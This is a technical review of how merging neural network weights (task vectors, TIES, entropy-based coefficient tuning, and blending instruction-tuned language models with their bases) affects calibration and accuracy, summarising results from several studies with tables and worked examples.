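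Suppose there are two possible answers, the pretrained model is undecided (m_pre = 0), and the task's own vector adds 8 to the margin. The parent then gives the right answer with a confidence of 0.9997. With λ = 0.3 and no interference, the merged model's margin is 2.4, and it still gives the right answer, with a confidence of 0.92. If interference subtracts 3 from that margin, the model gives the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.65. If it subtracts 6, the model's confidence in the wrong answer is 0.97.

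Scaling the task vectors down should therefore mainly lower confidence, while interference should mainly cause errors, some of them confident. A merged model would tend to be underconfident if scaling has the larger effect and overconfident if interference does. These are inferences from a linear approximation. Scaling can also cause errors if the pretrained model scores a wrong answer highest and the weakened task vector is too small to change that.

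Task vectors for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, but they can still interfere. Each interference term e depends on the angle between another task's vector and the gradient of the margin, which may not point along the task's own vector. Interference also grows with the length of the other vectors. Yoshida and colleagues found that a tenfold higher learning rate made task vectors five to seven times as long. If one of two perpendicular vectors is five times as long as the other, their sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the longer vector and only 0.20 with the shorter. When one of eight image models was trained with the higher learning rate, the average accuracy of a TIES merge fell from 74.0% to 59.1%.

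Interference can also be systematic. According to *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, merging can overcount knowledge that several parents share, which makes the merged model rely too heavily on a few common patterns. If eight task vectors contain the same component, adding them at λ = 0.3 gives that component 2.4 times its original strength. This could make the merged model more confident than any parent on inputs that fit the shared pattern.

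### How scaling a task vector changes calibration

The simplest test of the scaling effect uses a single task vector, so there is no interference. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) fine-tuned Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. It then multiplied the resulting task vector by different values of λ and measured accuracy on 743 English questions along with ECE.

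| λ | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.9 | 29.6 |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 26.6 |
| 0.5 | 89.6 | 16.8 |
| 0.7 | 91.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 91.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 92.6 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 91.8 | 5.8 |

Halving the task vector lowered accuracy by three points but made ECE about four times as large. ECE doesn't normally distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but here some of it must have come from underconfidence, as the linear account predicts. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the model's error rate. At λ = 0.3, the model got 15% of the English questions wrong, or 20% when a further 322 multilingual questions are included. Its ECE was 26.6%, so at least six points must have come from underconfidence.

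Khan and colleagues used the full fine-tuned model's temperature throughout. Fitting a new temperature to the scaled-down model could probably remove much of this error. Their figures apply when a developer merges a model and deploys it without refitting the temperature.

Scaling a task vector beyond its trained length may also hurt calibration. For Laya, ECE rose from 4.0% to 5.8% as λ went from 1 to 1.5. The likely cause is overconfidence, since a longer vector usually means larger logit margins.

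### Direct measurements on merged models

Few papers on multi-task merging report ECE. The most detailed comparison also comes from Khan and colleagues, who trained four specialist versions of Laya, each for one task: coping with misleading names for the answer options, sorting requests to a human resources department, ignoring instructions planted in the text, and handling long, padded documents. They computed each task vector relative to a plain fine-tuned model and measured how much of each specialist's gain over that model remained after merging. The "sum" below adds the four vectors at full strength, and λ = 0.25 gives the average of the four specialists.

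| Model | Accuracy (%) | Specialist gains kept (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuned model | 92.6 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Four specialists run singly, mean | 93.0 | 100 | 3.8 |
| Average, λ = 0.25 | 94.3 | 52 | 2.6 |
| TIES, top 20% of changes, λ = 1 | 94.1 | 64 | 3.2 |
| Sum, λ = 1 | 83.6 | 42 | 10.3 |
| Sum after DARE drops 90% | 83.1 | 38 | 9.9 |
| Ensemble averaging logits | 94.9 | 36 | 2.2 |
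| Ensemble averaging probabilities | 94.6 | 28 | 1.5 |
| One model trained on all the data, two seeds | 92.9, 93.5 | 120, 116 | 5.0, 1.4 |

The average and TIES were about as well calibrated as the specialists. The sum was much worse, and DARE didn't repair it. The sum adds all four specialists' differences from the plain model to the plain model, which gives the four specialists' weights minus three times the plain model's weights. This was so harmful because it takes the network well outside the region between its parents. The random quirks of the plain model's training run are also in all four differences, so they are added four times.

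Among the other models, averaged probabilities were best calibrated, followed by averaged logits and then averaged weights, which fits the earlier account of soups and ensembles. But the gaps are too small to prove much. Two models trained on all the data with the same settings but different seeds had ECEs of 5.0% and 1.4%, so a difference of a point or two between merging methods could easily be chance. The gap between 10% and 3% is harder to attribute to chance.

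The specialists were also unusually similar for a multi-task merge. Each shared about four fifths of its training data with the plain model, and they all answered the same kind of question. Ensembling by averaging probabilities gave the best calibration but lost 72% of the specialists' gains, so a low ECE is weak evidence that a combined model has kept their skills.

*DeltaMerge-LowRes* (2026) measured calibration in a more varied combination, merging weight changes from learning a language with those from learning a task, for languages with little training data. On text classification, TIES had a lower ECE than the task vector alone in Hausa (9.6% against 15.1%), Swahili (4.7% against 9.0%) and Yoruba (13.6% against 17.4%). NLL improved in all three languages, but accuracy fell by about two points in Swahili and Yoruba, so better accuracy can't explain the better NLL in those two. A plausible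 explanation is that the task-only models were overconfident and merging lowered their confidence by weakening the task signal.

*ReForge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured ECE on image tasks for merged CLIP ViT-B/32 models. It lowered ECE by sampling several versions of the merged weights from a probability distribution and averaging the predictions of this small ensemble.

### Calibrated parents can merge badly

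If a merge weakens each task's signal, parents with large logit margins can lose more of that margin before their predictions change. DisTaC, by Yoshida and colleagues, suggests that this matters a great deal for image models. They fine-tuned CLIP on eight tasks: cars, textures, satellite images, traffic signs, handwritten digits, aerial scenes, general scenes and house numbers. They trained one set of parents in the usual way and another with label smoothing, which makes models less confident.

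Normally the training target gives the right answer a probability of 1. With K classes, smoothing of strength α changes the target to 1 − α + α/K for the right answer and α/K for each wrong one. With ten classes and α = 0.1, these are 0.91 and 0.01, and the training loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.91/0.01) ≈ 4.5. Without smoothing, a larger margin on a correctly classified example always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the margin up.

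Smoothing at 0.1 hardly affected the parents' accuracy, which averaged 89.8% on ViT-B/32 with it and 89.9% without. But it increased the entropy of their predictions by up to a thousand times, and the merged models became far less accurate. The study covered task arithmetic, TIES and five other merging methods. Consensus TA keeps only the changes that matter to several tasks, and EMR-Merging stores a small mask for each task next to the shared weights. TSVM and Iso-CTS split the task vectors into separate directions and rebalance them, and WUDI-Merging searches for merged weights with little interference. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks on ViT-B/32.

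| Merging method | Ordinary parents (%) | Parents with smoothing of 0.1 (%) | Smoothed parents after DisTaC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 70.4 | 51.0 | 63.6 |
| TIES | 74.0 | 54.5 | 68.7 |
| Consensus TA | 74.8 | 54.6 | 67.7 |
| EMR-Merging | 88.5 | 39.2 | 70.3 |
| TSVM | 83.3 | 60.7 | 81.5 |
| Iso-CTS | 81.0 | 72.5 | 69.0 |
| WUDI-Merging | 85.5 | 38.0 | 73.8 |

The pretrained model scores 47.3% without fine-tuning, so task arithmetic lost most of what its parents had learned, and two merging methods scored below the pretrained model. Other training methods that lower confidence had a similar effect. TSVM reached only 60.9% with parents trained by Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and 69.3% with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well.

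Smoothing of 0.1 made the parents underconfident, so this result alone wouldn't show that good calibration harms merging. Yoshida and colleagues therefore varied the smoothing strength. The parents were strongly overconfident without smoothing and well calibrated with smoothing of 0.01. Merged accuracy fell steadily as smoothing increased, so the well-calibrated parents produced less accurate merged models than the overconfident ones.

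Calibration was measured only for the parents. The merged models may have been overconfident, underconfident or neither, and the accuracy results don't show which. If smaller margins caused the damage, smoothing must have weakened each task's signal more than it weakened interference from the other tasks. Otherwise both would have shrunk together and most answers would have stayed the same. That seems plausible, because smoothing limits the margin on the task a parent is learning but doesn't directly limit the parent's effects on other tasks.

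The paper's own theoretical explanation is more general. Adding a calibration penalty with a small weight μ to the training loss moves each task vector by an amount proportional to μ. To first order, the merged model's loss on a task changes by the gradient of that loss multiplied by these shifts. This change can be positive or negative, so the derivation shows that calibrating the parents can harm a merge, but not that it usually will.

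The language results are less consistent. Yoshida and colleagues tested four merging methods on RoBERTa-base, RoBERTa-large and Llama 2 7B, using four text classification tasks. In five of the twelve combinations of method and model, the merged model kept a larger share of its parent models' performance when the parents had low confidence. With TIES, the share rose from 80.7% to 84.0% on RoBERTa-large but fell from 80.7% to 47.5% on Llama 2.

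*Are we Merging the Right Models?* gives another reason not to assume that more confident parents always merge better. It fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 language models in five domains for between 25% and 500% of the best number of training steps. Plain averaging got much worse when the parents had trained too long, while merges that discard many of the weight changes did best with parents trained well past the best number of steps. Long training often makes models overconfident, but it also changes much else, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

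Temperature scaling probably avoids the conflict between calibration and merging. A temperature fitted after training can stay outside the weights, so a developer can use it when running the parent model alone and leave it out of the merge. Only calibration methods that change the weights, such as label smoothing, alter what goes into the merged model.

### Making the parents overconfident first

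DisTaC repairs low-confidence parents by distillation, which means training a "student" network to reproduce a "teacher" network's probabilities. Both start as copies of the parent. During training, the method divides the student's logits by 10 but not the teacher's, so the student must produce logits about ten times as large to match. Where the teacher has a margin of 2 and a confidence of 0.88, a perfect student would have a margin of 20. The method removes the division after training, leaving a student that usually gives the teacher's answers but with nearly complete confidence.

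This needs images from each task but no labels. Yoshida and colleagues ran it for 500 steps, which took about three seconds per model on two data-centre GPUs. They used a penalty to keep the student's weights close to the parent's. Most of the fall in entropy came in the first 100 steps, with almost no change in accuracy.

Merging the students instead of the smoothed parents raised TSVM's accuracy from 60.7% to 81.5% on ViT-B/32, close to the 83.3% it reached with ordinary parents. On the larger ViT-L/14, EMR-Merging's accuracy rose from 27.4% to 92.3%. The exception was Iso-CTS, the method that smoothing had hurt least. DisTaC lowered its accuracy from 72.5% to 69.0% on ViT-B/32, but raised it from 80.8% to 86.1% on ViT-L/14. The recovery was only partial for task arithmetic, TIES and Consensus TA, but it supports the view that low confidence was a large part of the problem.

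Yoshida and colleagues advise developers to make the parent models overconfident, merge them, and then calibrate the merged model, for example by temperature scaling. They tested the first two steps but didn't measure the merged models' ECE before or after recalibration, so it is still unknown whether the last step restores reliable confidence across eight tasks.

### Choosing a merge by its entropy

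Some merging methods reward confidence directly. AdaMerging, the method of Yang and colleagues, gives each task vector its own coefficient, or a separate coefficient for each layer of the network. It has no labels with which to measure accuracy, so it adjusts the coefficients to make the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test inputs as low in entropy as possible:

minimise over λ₁, …, λ_n: Σ H(p(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_nτ_n)),

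where p is the merged model's probability distribution for input x, H is its entropy, and the sum runs over inputs from all the tasks.

To justify this, Yang and colleagues compared the entropy of each prediction with its loss on eight image tasks. The rank correlation was 0.87, so inputs with low-entropy predictions usually had low loss. On ViT-B/32, the layer-by-layer version of the method averaged 80.1% accuracy over the eight tasks, compared with 69.1% for task arithmetic.

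But the correlation is across different inputs to the same model, whereas AdaMerging compares different models on the same inputs. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a constant confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. If a change to its weights raises every confidence to 0.99 without changing any answers, entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.08 bits, but NLL rises from 0.61 to 1.39 nats and ECE rises from zero to 0.29. AdaMerging can change only a few coefficients, which limits how much it can inflate confidence, but its objective doesn't penalise confident mistakes.

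Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *CALM* that entropy is misleading where the starting merge is wrong. AdaMerging starts from a model equivalent to one merged by task arithmetic, and they found that this model misclassified almost all examples of many classes in the texture and aerial-scene tasks. Lowering entropy on those examples can make the model more confident in its wrong answers.

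Their alternative uses the parents' confidence. For each class, it selects the unlabelled examples on which the task's own parent has the lowest entropy, labels them with that parent's answers, and uses them to decide which weight changes to keep. CALM reached 87.7% on the eight image tasks. When Yan and colleagues changed only how they used the unlabelled data, their selection clearly beat entropy minimisation and did about as well as true labels. This supports their objection, but it doesn't show that entropy minimisation usually lowers accuracy. Even on the two tasks they singled out, layer-by-layer AdaMerging was more accurate than task arithmetic, at 59.1% against 50.4% for textures and 79.2% against 66.7% for aerial scenes.

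The objection looks stronger on language tasks. Cho and colleagues tested AdaMerging on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. It averaged 0.499 with one coefficient per task and 0.482 with one per layer, both below task arithmetic at 0.514. Scores on some individual tasks changed much more than the averages. With one coefficient per task, the score for judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) rose from 0.63 to 0.81, while the score for recognising duplicate questions fell from 0.59 to 0.22.

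*Merging in a Bottle* (2024) also tried an entropy loss, for merging language models, and notes that this loss, unlike some alternatives, does not refer to the parents' outputs. It therefore does not penalize the merged model for becoming more confident than all of its parents. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), which merges medical-imaging models, gives more weight to the parents with the lowest entropy on the current batch of images. Under this rule, an overconfident parent would get more weight than an equally accurate, well-calibrated one.

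Minimising entropy may also make confidence less useful as a warning signal. High entropy on an unfamiliar image can alert a user to a likely mistake, but AdaMerging adjusts the model to reduce entropy on the inputs it is about to classify. Yang and colleagues merged four image models and measured accuracy on corrupted test images. AdaMerging had a higher average accuracy than task arithmetic under all seven kinds of corruption. On satellite images, however, its accuracy was lower under three: 30.8% against 49.1% with impulse noise, 41.2% against 55.4% with Gaussian noise, and 43.6% against 60.1% with spatter. If entropy on those images also fell, the model became more confident while making more mistakes. Comparing AUROC before and after the adjustment would show whether low confidence still indicated likely errors.

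## Can blending a tuned language model with its base restore calibration?

Developers often release a language model in two versions. The base model has learned to predict text, and the instruction-tuned model has had further training in following requests and holding a conversation. Blending the two means keeping only part of what that further training changed:

θ_blend = θ_base + λ(θ_tuned − θ_base),

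with λ between 0 (the base model) and 1 (the tuned model). This is task arithmetic with a single task vector, so no other task interferes. Tuning often makes language models overconfident, and a smaller λ might undo some of that, but it might also undo what the tuning was for.

### What instruction tuning does to confidence

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten answer options per question, tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma-3-12B from 0.024 to 0.533, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. ECE rose in all eight models, with the smallest increase in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.059 to 0.191.

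Tuning hurt calibration because it raised confidence without raising accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, tuning raised the mean confidence of Gemma models from around 40% to over 90%, while Gemma-3-12B's accuracy barely changed, from 34.7% to 33.6%.

Other groups have found the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of models on MMLU, an older test with four options per question. They also separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template, the fixed markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant turns. Tuning alone raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the template added another 2.7. They computed ECE over all four options instead of just the top answer, so their values aren't comparable with those of Hu and colleagues.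 In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) report that tuning raised confidence and worsened calibration in three more pairs, with little change in accuracy.

Tuning does not always worsen calibration, although Hu and colleagues call this loss universal. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and tuned models at sorting requests by what the user wants. Tuning worsened ECE in five pairs and improved it in three, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which became less calibrated on MMLU-Pro. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066 in the sorting task but rose from 0.063 to 0.451 on MMLU-Pro. The sorting study used only an approximate measure of confidence, taken from free text. Still, the damage seems to depend on the task and on how confidence is measured.

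### The Gemma blends

Hu and colleagues made blends with λ at every tenth between 0 and 1, mainly using SLERP and without any training. They measured ECE on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH (23 difficult reasoning tasks). They measured how much of the tuned behaviour survived with IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum length. The table gives some of their results for Gemma-3-12B. The "straight line" column shows what the ECE would be if it changed in proportion to λ.

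| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | ECE on a straight line | IFEval (%) | Hardest MATH problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.173 | 0.177 | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 0.279 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 0.380 | 55.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.395 | 0.431 | 67.1 | 52.9 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 0.482 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
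| 1 (tuned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

The half-way blend answers more questions correctly than either the base or the tuned model, and it removes about half of the damage tuning did to calibration. But it loses about half of what tuning had added on IFEval. The blend at 0.9 keeps nearly all of the instruction following, but it loses about two thirds of the tuned model's gain on a toxicity test, and its ECE is still 0.430.

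A developer could get similar trade-offs without merging, by sending a random share λ of the questions to the tuned model and the rest to the base. Accuracy and IFEval would then lie on the straight line between the two models' scores. ECE would lie on the line or below it, because errors in opposite directions can cancel when the two models' answers fall in the same confidence bin. A blend that only reaches the line is therefore no better than splitting the questions at random.

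By this standard, the half-way Gemma blend gains accuracy but little else. Its accuracy is three points above the line, its IFEval score is slightly below it, and its ECE is only 0.014 below it. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so three extra points of accuracy should lower ECE by 0.030 if confidence stays on the line. The smaller drop suggests that the blend's confidence is, if anything, slightly above the midpoint of its parents', so the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy.

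Blends closer to the tuned model do better than dilution. At 0.9, ECE is 0.052 below the line and accuracy is only 1.4 points above it, so most of the difference must come from lower confidence. IFEval is about five points above the line. Gemma-3-27B shows a larger effect. At 0.9 its ECE is 0.341, compared with 0.434 on the line and 0.478 for the tuned model, and IFEval drops only from 80.6% to 77.6%. Even so, this blend removes less than a third of the calibration error that tuning added.

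Hu and colleagues also report that the accuracy gains grow with model size. On MMLU-Pro, the best blends of Gemma-3-12B and 27B beat their tuned parents by more than four points, whereas smaller Gemma models gained little. But tuning had made the 12B and 27B models less accurate than their bases, so the blends beat the better parent, the base, by 1.9 and 2.5 points. The Qwen2.5 gains don't rise steadily with size. The best SLERP blend beat the tuned parent by 1.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 5.1 at 3 billion and 2.8 at 7 billion.

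The choice of merging method made little difference. At the halfway point, Gemma-3-12B had an ECE of 0.265 with SLERP, 0.266 with plain averaging and 0.282 with DARE and TIES combined. SLERP and averaging give almost the same result when two weight vectors are nearly parallel, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the method matters little.

### Llama and the last tenth

The results for Llama-3.1-8B look much more impressive. On BBH, the blend at λ = 0.9 had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.198 for the tuned model and 0.025 for the base, and it was slightly more accurate than the tuned model (51.0% against 50.7%). If ECE changed linearly with λ between the base and tuned models, it would have been 0.181. On MMLU-Pro, the blend matched the tuned model's accuracy of 37.7%, and its ECE was 0.064 instead of 0.191, almost as good as the base model's.

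Dilution can't explain why undoing a tenth of the weight change removed 72% of the increase in ECE on BBH. Suppose that on a two-answer question the base model has a logit margin of 0.5 and the tuned model a margin of 4, for confidences of 0.62 and 0.98. If the margin changed linearly between them, the blend at 0.9 would have a margin of 3.65 and a confidence of 0.97, barely lower than the tuned model's.

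It also removed much of the instruction following. Llama's IFEval score fell from 73.0% to 39.2%, losing half of what tuning had added, and its score on the hardest MATH problems fell from 19.9% to 15.3%. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly at 0.9. Its ECE on MMLU-Pro dropped from 0.451 to 0.277, well below the line, but its IFEval score dropped from 71.4% to 56.8%. So the models whose calibration recovered most were no longer good substitutes for the tuned originals, and the Gemma models that remained good substitutes recovered less.

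For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, the rise in ECE between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1 is oddly large. Each 0.1 increase in λ from 0 to 0.9 raised ECE by between 0.035 and 0.055. The step from 0.9 to 1 raised it by 0.103, and the step from 1 to 1.1 raised it by only 0.015. Nothing in the blending formula makes λ = 1 special, so one would expect a smoother curve.

A difference in prompts could produce such a jump. Hu and colleagues don't say whether they used the chat template for the tuned models, the blends or both. For Llama-3.1-8B, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the template raised the tuned model's ECE on MMLU from 0.118 to 0.167. If only the tuned parents had the template, some of the apparent recovery at 0.9 would come from the prompt rather than the weights. This is a guess, and behaviour may instead change abruptly as the weights approach those of the tuned model. Running every blend and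 both parents with identical prompts would show which explanation is right.

### Do flat and sharp minima explain the recovery?

Hu and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. In their account, tuning moves a model into a sharp minimum, a narrow region of weights where small changes raise the loss quickly and predictions are very confident. The base model is in a broader, flatter region, connected to the sharp minimum by a path of low loss, so blending moves the weights back towards the flatter region, where calibration is better. They offer this as an interpretation and say they have no formal theory of why a blend can be more accurate than both the base and tuned models.

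The evidence is strongest for the path connecting the base and tuned models. *Thinking at the Right Size* (2026) found that loss and accuracy change smoothly along the line between base and post-trained models, and the Gemma blends do not collapse at any λ between 0 and 1.

There is also some evidence that base models sit in broad, flat regions of the loss landscape. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted models' weights in random directions and found that benchmark scores stayed the same up to a certain distance, then collapsed. The stable region was wide for general language ability and often narrower for skills added later, such as coding, although in the Llama and Qwen models it was just as wide for safety. However, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining makes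 base models more sensitive to changes in their weights, so a modern base model, trained on a very large amount of text, may not sit in an especially flat region.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from flatness to calibration. Accuracy is flat in the regions that Chen and colleagues describe, but they note that a model's confidence may change inside such a region without any loss of ability. When they used likelihood-based benchmarks, the score changed continuously instead of staying flat.

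In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tested the link directly by tracking sharpness and ECE while training small networks on CIFAR-10. With stochastic gradient descent, the correlation between sharpness and ECE on test data was 0.97. With AdamW, which is commonly used for language models, it was only 0.15. Sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks out flat regions, produced flatter networks, but their calibration error on the training data peaked about as high as with ordinary training. Morosini and colleagues trace both sharpness and miscalibration to logit margins, and prove that the same function of the margins limits both.

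Margins also offer a simpler explanation of the blends, without any claim about minima. Tuning widens the margins, including on questions the model gets wrong, and a smaller λ narrows them again. This fits Gemma-3-12B reasonably well, but it doesn't explain Llama's sudden recovery at 0.9, as the example with margins of 0.5 and 4 shows. It also doesn't explain why the blends get more answers right.

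*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in base models' internal activity that correlates with confidence. Adding this direction to the tuned versions' activity changed their stated confidence in all three model families. Tuning therefore hadn't erased the base model's signal, but the tuned models may use it poorly. If so, a blend could make the existing signal easier to use without needing to restore lost information.

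### Coefficients above 1

When Hu and colleagues set λ above 1 with Gemma-3-12B, all the results got worse. If λ below 1 weakens the effects of tuning, λ above 1 might be expected to strengthen them.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | Hardest MATH problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| 1.1 | 38.4 | 0.548 | 75.4 | 55.1 |
| 1.5 | 29.5 | 0.608 | 58.8 | 33.9 |
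| 2 | 11.6 | 0.672 | 10.4 | 0.6 |

Mean confidence probably fell between λ = 1 and λ = 2, even though ECE rose. It can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so it was at most 93% at λ = 1 and 79% at λ = 2. Accuracy fell much further, to about the level of guessing among ten options.

Curvature helps explain why going past the tuned model is so much riskier than stopping short of it. If a quantity curves at a constant rate c along the line through the two models, it differs from the straight line through its values at those models by c·λ(λ−1)/2. Between the models, this difference is at most c/8 in size, because training has fixed the value at both ends. At λ = 1.5 it is three times that maximum, and at λ = 2 it is eight times. Real networks don't curve at a constant rate, but an extrapolated point still has trained models on only one side of it.

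The formula also suggests that extrapolation should be safer when the two models are close together, since c grows with the square of the distance between them. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) improved several released models by extrapolating past the later of two checkpoints. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extrapolated slightly beyond one of two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that had been trained with reinforcement learning to write code. The extrapolated model solved seven hard problems that none of the blends between the two versions could solve, though the blends solved twelve that it couldn't. Neither result concerns calibration, but they show that coefficients above 1 don't always cause the collapse seen in Gemma.

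### Blending or temperature scaling?

Temperature scaling is the obvious alternative, since it reduces overconfidence without changing the weights. Hu and colleagues object that it can't improve accuracy, needs labelled examples for each task, and doesn't improve open-ended writing. They didn't report the ECE of a temperature-scaled tuned model alongside that of their blends, so their results don't show which is better calibrated.

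The point about accuracy is sound, and the difference on MMLU-Pro is a few percentage points. The point about labels is less convincing, because finding the best λ for a model also takes labelled tests. Hu and colleagues recommend a default of 0.5, which requires no labels, but at that setting Gemma-3-12B still has an ECE of 0.265 and has lost 30 points on IFEval. Using a temperature only to read off confidence would leave the tuned model's IFEval score at 77.1%.

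Results from another tuned model suggest that simple rescaling can remove most of the calibration error. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a confidence measure based on the entropy of the model's output had an ECE of 0.182 over 790 questions. Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a scale, cut this to 0.021. The AUROC was 0.599, so confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, and this kind of rescaling doesn't improve that because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. No Gemma-3-12B blend that followed instructions well came near an ECE of 0.021, though the two experiments used different models and questions.

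The case for blending is stronger in open-ended writing. Tuned models tend to repeat themselves when asked for several ideas. On NoveltyBench, which scores both the quality and the variety of answers, some Gemma-3-12B blends offered a better combination of the two than either parent. Hu and colleagues also used SimBench, where a model predicts how groups of people divide their answers to survey questions and experiments. The best blend scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base. So a developer who wants more varied output has a reason to blend. One who only wants trustworthy confidence and has labelled data would probably do better with rescaling, though the two methods can be combined.

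### Beyond multiple choice

All of the ECE results for these blends come from multiple-choice questions, where the model's confidence is the probability it gives to one of a few listed answers. People mostly use tuned models to write text, where the effects of tuning are less uniform. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of two coding models. Tuning made both more certain of programs that failed their tests. But it also made the confidence of one of them, DeepSeek-Coder, better at separating working programs from failing ones. The base model tended to be more certain of its failing programs, while the tuned model tended slightly to be more certain of its working ones, with an AUROC of about 0.57. Blending this model back towards its base might lower its confidence but also make that confidence a worse guide to which programs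 work.

When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models directly for their confidence as a percentage, even the base models were poorly calibrated, with ECEs between 0.17 and 0.52. The tuned models were worse, at 0.41 to 0.71 with the chat template. In this case, neither model in the blend is well calibrated to begin with. Tuned models also stated confidence 16 to 27 points higher, on average, when an answer appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user.

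Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes their confidence before this thinking, which concerns whether the model can solve the question at all, from their confidence afterward, which concerns whether the particular answer it reached is right. A single ECE can't cover both. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) blended models that answer directly with models that think first, and found that a larger share of the thinking model usually brought higher accuracy and longer answers. Some blends were both more accurate and briefer than the thinking model. Accuracy and length don't show whether the blends' confidence, before or after thinking, was any more reliable.

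### EpiCaR and other tests

The closest independent test of blending for calibration is in *EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), which compares blending with its own training method. That method builds on STaR, in which a model writes solutions to mathematics problems and then trains on the ones that reached the right answer. EpiCaR also shows the model its solutions, each followed by the question of whether the answer is correct, and trains it to reply "yes" to the right ones and "no" to the wrong ones. The model's confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

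They blended the STaR models with their bases in steps of 0.2 and reported the λ with the best overall result. Each cell below gives accuracy on the MATH problems, followed by ECE.

| Model | Base | STaR | STaR blended with base | EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3%, 0.841 | 3.5%, 0.838 | 3.5%, 0.838 | 3.3%, 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6%, 0.376 | 7.4%, 0.382 | 7.6%, 0.377 | 8.6%, 0.108 |
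| Llama-3-8B | 13.3%, 0.496 | 13.5%, 0.494 | 13.7%, 0.492 | 14.4%, 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4%, 0.101 | 38.2%, 0.124 | 42.0%, 0.111 | 42.3%, 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7%, 0.093 | 43.2%, 0.273 | 42.6%, 0.240 | 43.5%, 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9%, 0.196 | 49.5%, 0.179 | 48.1%, 0.190 | 49.8%, 0.131 |

EpiCaR had a lower ECE than the blend in four of the six models and a higher ECE in the smallest model of each family. But this comparison gave blending little opportunity to restore calibration. The Llama base models were already badly calibrated by this measure, and STaR hardly changed them, so they had no lost calibration to recover.

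Only Qwen-3-4B resembles the case Hu and colleagues studied, with a fairly well-calibrated base and clear damage from tuning. Its blends behaved much like dilution. At λ = 0.4, ECE was 0.143, compared with 0.165 on the straight line between the base and tuned models, and accuracy was 41.6%, almost exactly on the line. At λ = 0.8, ECE was 0.240, compared with 0.237 on the line. No blend was more accurate than the STaR model.

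Blending can lower ECE while making a model's confidence less informative, as happened with Qwen-3-1.7B. EpiCaR raised this model's AUROC from 0.408 to 0.637, so its confidence went from misleading to somewhat informative, but ECE tripled. Blending the EpiCaR model with its base at λ = 0.4 lowered ECE to 0.099 but also lowered AUROC to 0.497, which is chance level. Temperature scaling the unblended EpiCaR model lowered ECE to 0.079 without changing the order of its confidences. Hu and colleagues reported ECE without AUROC, so a similar loss could have gone unnoticed in their blends.

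Temperature scaling also had limits in these experiments, reducing the ECE of the Llama-3-8B STaR model only from 0.494 to 0.381. Dividing logits can't move a probability of "yes" from above 0.5 to below it, so a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything and is right 13% of the time will keep an ECE of at least about 0.37. Platt scaling would avoid this because it also adds an offset to the logits.

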